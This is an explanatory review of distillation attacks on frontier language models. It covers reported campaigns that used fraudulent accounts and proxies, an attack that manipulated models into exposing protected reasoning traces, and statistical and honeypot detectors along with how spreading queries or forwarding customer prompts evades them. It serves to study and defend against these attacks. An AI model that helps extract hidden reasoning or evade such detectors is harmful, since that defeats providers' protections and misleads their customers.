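It is still an open question how much either would improve a replica. The experiments by Libon, Javaheri and Zhang and their colleagues all used ordinary queries, as did the campaigns Anthropic has described. OpenAI's decision to stop new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027 will make the question less important for its models.

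### What the providers report

Anthropic published its first count of alleged distillation traffic in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). The company accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its response) with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly went through proxy services that resell it.

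Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers in September. All the counts in the table are lower limits. The last column divides each September count by the length of its period, taking May to July as 92 days.

| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
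| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None | | |

Between these two reports, Anthropic also attributed 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a US policy organisation. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two Alibaba figures should not be added together.

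The counts are a poor measure of how much training data anyone obtained. In most of its calls over ten days in June, Zhipu asked Claude to clean up material that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days and gave them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic concludes only that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Neither report gives the number of distinct prompts, which Libon and colleagues treat as a separate limit on the attacker.

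That limit may barely apply to a company with its own customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also forwarded customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge, and Xiaomi replayed saved user sessions through it. Such requests give a company a steady supply of realistic prompts for the tasks its replica must do well. By contrast, the attacker in Libon and colleagues' main test had 5,231 school mathematics problems.

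The alleged campaigns used Claude for more than producing examples to imitate. DeepSeek had it grade answers against rubrics, as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues designed LoRD for an attacker without a reward model. Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and internal software, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. A defence that makes reasoning traces hard to imitate would do little to prevent these uses.

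### Attempts to obtain full reasoning traces

Text-only threat models usually assume that a provider who shows only summaries has kept the full reasoning secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who manipulated the model into reproducing protected reasoning as visible text. They did this without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

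*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July, then counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. The company has since fixed the bug that the operators exploited, which involved the encrypted copies of reasoning that APIs give to customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained Claude's reasoning through a similar weakness.

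This campaign was much smaller than those in the table, but a full trace is far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary answer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their replicas on traces for only 10,000 questions. If most of the 16,000 prompts succeeded, the attackers would have collected more traces than that in two days. OpenAI has not said how many succeeded.

Both companies have since made full traces harder to obtain. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prevents new API accounts from changing the messages that come before a piece of reasoning, and OpenAI drops the reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The 0.2% rate applies only to the attacks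 OpenAI tried, and attackers who fail will look for others. Even at that rate, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 traces, although a provider would have a good chance of noticing that many attempts.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Hiding the reasoning harms every customer, including those who would never train a model.

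### Attribution and replies

The US government has made broader accusations than the providers. In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

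Anthropic gives the most detail on how it identified the companies. It matched IP addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests across accounts. It says that request metadata let it trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fit its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

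Matching names, timing and infrastructure are the right kind of evidence, and they would be hard to explain as coincidence. But Anthropic has published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its account. Shared proxies also make the count for each company somewhat uncertain, since some of the accounts that Anthropic links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

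OpenAI has disclosed less. It attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and is unsure whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that the company cited no technical evidence and declined to share more, for security reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Moonshot of similar behaviour in the same summer, which makes each account more credible, but the accounts are not fully independent because providers share information about suspected attackers.

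The agencies' advisory contains errors, or at least loose wording. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, after the period the advisory gives and months after the original R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain the entries. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, but they make the lists an unreliable record of which models contributed to which.

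China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. It said that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic and the agencies also call distillation legitimate when the model's owner allows it. The dispute is over whether the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of use, which the ministry denies.

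The companies themselves have said less publicly. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article included no reply when it was published. According to SCSP, Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about GPU supply.

Some commentators have questioned whether the accusers are in a position to complain. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This is a fair criticism of the company's consistency, but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

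### How much the copied data helped

Anthropic says that Alibaba used transcripts from Claude to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't estimate how much the transcripts improved those models. The company also reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The agencies assert that the accused companies saved a great deal of time and money.

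OpenAI has run a more informative experiment. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, includes a section on why exact reasoning traces matter for cybersecurity. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, two student models started from the same base model. One learned from full traces and the other from the summaries and final answers that customers see. The model trained on full traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, and O’Shei adds that its advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

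OpenAI's comparison is consistent with Javaheri and colleagues' more pessimistic results for summaries, because their attacker first expanded the summaries into complete solutions. OpenAI's comparison shows how much more useful a trace is than an unexpanded summary, so it probably overstates how well summaries protect against an attacker who rebuilds the missing steps.

Benchmark trends can't show how much Chinese models have gained from distillation. SCSP uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks, but cautions that the index cannot separate gains due to distillation from Chinese companies' own engineering. By SCSP's approximate figures, the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the period in which the gap shrank came before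 late 2024, the earliest date that the agencies give for the campaigns.

The effect of the copied data also depends on what the company does with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the number of outputs an attacker can obtain and the computing power available for training as factors. Measuring the data's contribution directly would require training the same model with and without it, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

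### Detecting a campaign across many queries

A single prompt rarely reveals an attack. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as any customer might. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn this idea into a statistical test. Their detector collects 1,500 queries at a time, called a window, and uses an embedding model to turn each query into a vector. It then compares the window with past queries from honest users, called the reference. Write S for the average similarity between two sets of vectors, which falls as the vectors get further apart. The score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

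MMD² = S(window, window) + S(reference, reference) − 2 · S(window, reference)

In an ordinary window, all three averages are about equal, so the score is close to zero. Suppose instead that the average similarity is 0.30 among honest queries, 0.50 among new queries, and 0.25 between the two groups. The score is then 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. Repeated prompts on a narrow subject raise the score because they are more similar to one another and less similar to honest queries.

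To set the alarm threshold, the detector makes 1,000 comparisons between pairs of honest batches and takes the score that 95% of them fall below, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, alongside older detectors that they adapted to the same task. The table shows how often honest windows and windows with different shares of attack queries set off an alarm.

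| Detector | Honest | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The MMD detector's false alarm rate was only 0.3%, although a threshold at the 95th percentile should produce a rate of about 5%. This is probably because the detector sets its threshold using single comparisons but averages each new window's score over 20 reference batches, which removes much of the random variation.

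### The false-alarm problem

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% can produce more false alarms than real ones, because attacks are rare. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 windows, and 100 of them consist entirely of attack queries. The detector finds all 100 but also flags about 300 honest windows, so only a quarter of the alarms are real. If attack queries make up 5% of the queries in each of those 100 windows, the detector finds 59, and the share of real alarms falls to 16%. With the Mahalanobis detector, that share would be about 0.5%.

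The true rate of false alarms is probably higher than 0.3%. The honest queries in each test came from a stable source, such as film reviews or medical questions, and the detector had already processed other queries from that source. A commercial API serves thousands of different businesses, and its traffic changes constantly. The detector measures how unusual a window of queries is, and much unusual traffic is legitimate. A new customer who classifies a million insurance claims, or a researcher who runs a large benchmark, would also send repetitive queries on a narrow subject.

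Detection is also likely to miss a company that copies a model by forwarding its own customers' requests. These queries come from real people with ordinary purposes, so their content may look normal. Liu and colleagues' attack queries came from Wikipedia text, reading-comprehension prompts and a systematic exploration of medical topics, all of which are easier to tell apart from everyday use.

Spreading queries over many accounts makes the provider's task even harder. The 4,000 users in OpenAI's July case sent an average of four prompts each over two days, far too few to judge any account separately. The provider could group their prompts into about 11 windows only if it already knew which accounts belonged together. In a large provider's overall traffic, those prompts would make up much less than 5% of a typical window.

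Providers therefore rely heavily on signals other than query text. Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment methods or coordinate their activity, and the agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. These signals work well for detecting proxy services, but a proxy's customers may include ordinary people who have no other access to the model. In one network that Anthropic found, a single operator ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

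OpenAI bans several thousand to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to 新智元. The figure reflects the company's effort, but judging how well its detection works would also require estimates of how many banned accounts were honest and how many campaigns it missed.

False alarms do more harm when the provider acts more harshly, since a ban can stop a business from operating while an identity check is a nuisance. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the model's answers to suspected attackers. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous in medicine or engineering.

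### Honeypots

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong) proposes a milder defence, Knowledge Trap, which keeps answering suspected attackers truthfully but draws their queries toward useless subjects. It works in three steps.

1. The owner prepares 1,500 topics in a field such as medicine that are accurate but of no practical use, for example the ancient theory of the four humours. A language model proposes them, and the owner discards any that improve a test model's exam results by more than a small margin. Each topic links to three others.
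2. The software gives every incoming query a suspicion score.
3. Once the score passes a threshold, the software adds a sentence to each answer that mentions one of the prepared topics. An attacker who follows it up gets an answer that leads to more of them.

The suspicion score starts at 0.20. It rises by 0.15 if the query has at least eight tokens, by up to 0.15 if it contains words such as "define", "explain" or "which", and by up to 0.35 as the session gets longer. The threshold of 0.6 is low enough for ordinary users to cross. With the settings for a 500-query attack, a medical student who asks ordinary questions beginning with "explain" would cross it after about 70 queries. A user whose queries have at least eight tokens but none of those words would cross it after about 180. The session-length part of the score also uses the attacker's total query budget, which a real provider would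 not know.

Such a false alarm does little harm, since the student gets a correct answer with an irrelevant remark at the end. Dai and Dong used exam questions to represent honest users and found no loss of accuracy. But an extra sentence wouldn't change which option a model picks in an exam, so this test is unlikely to detect any annoyance to users.

The benefit was also small. Across medicine, finance and law, the defence reduced the replica's agreement with GPT-4.1 by an average of 6.2%. Dai and Dong also offer a theorem about the share of later queries that the trap absorbs. If the attacker has F other topics waiting, each added sentence introduces k prepared topics, and n queries remain, they put this share at no less than

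1 − (1 − k / (F + k))^n

This formula looks too optimistic. With k = 3, F = 97 and n = 100, it gives 95%, which is the chance that at least one of 100 random choices from 100 topics is a prepared one. The expected share of prepared topics among those choices is only 3%. The real share should be higher, because the trap keeps adding topics and the attacker prefers unfamiliar ones. But the theorem assumes only that the replica is on average at least as uncertain about the prepared topics as about the real ones, which doesn't seem enough to guarantee 95%.

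The trap depends on the attacker using earlier answers to choose new questions, and Dai and Dong acknowledge that it works less well against attackers who don't. It also starts later if the attacker splits the queries across several sessions. It would never work on a company that forwards its customers' requests, because the customers choose the questions.

### Transcripts bought from third parties

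Some of the accused companies may not need to query the victim model. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. MiniMax allegedly set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data.

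A buyer of transcripts has far less control than the attackers in most experiments, because it cannot choose the prompts, retry a failed one or ask a follow-up question. But every query came from a user who wanted the answer, so the buyer leaves no trace in the provider's logs for detectors of unusual queries to find. Altered responses would reach the transcripts only if the provider altered them for everyone. Hiding the full reasoning still helps, since a transcript contains only what the user received. The provider can also try to identify and ban the services that sell the transcripts.

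Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judges that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, which seems too hopeful after the summer of 2026. Martindale is right that attacks that use purchased conversations remain difficult to stop, and tighter controls on direct access would probably make purchased transcripts more valuable.

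### Legal measures

Providers' main legal tool is the contract with the customer. Anthropic accuses the companies of breaking its terms of service and its regional restrictions, but a company that buys transcripts from a vendor may never have agreed to those terms. A bill on the subject, H.R. 8283, was introduced in the US House. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI was still calling on Congress to legislate, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then.
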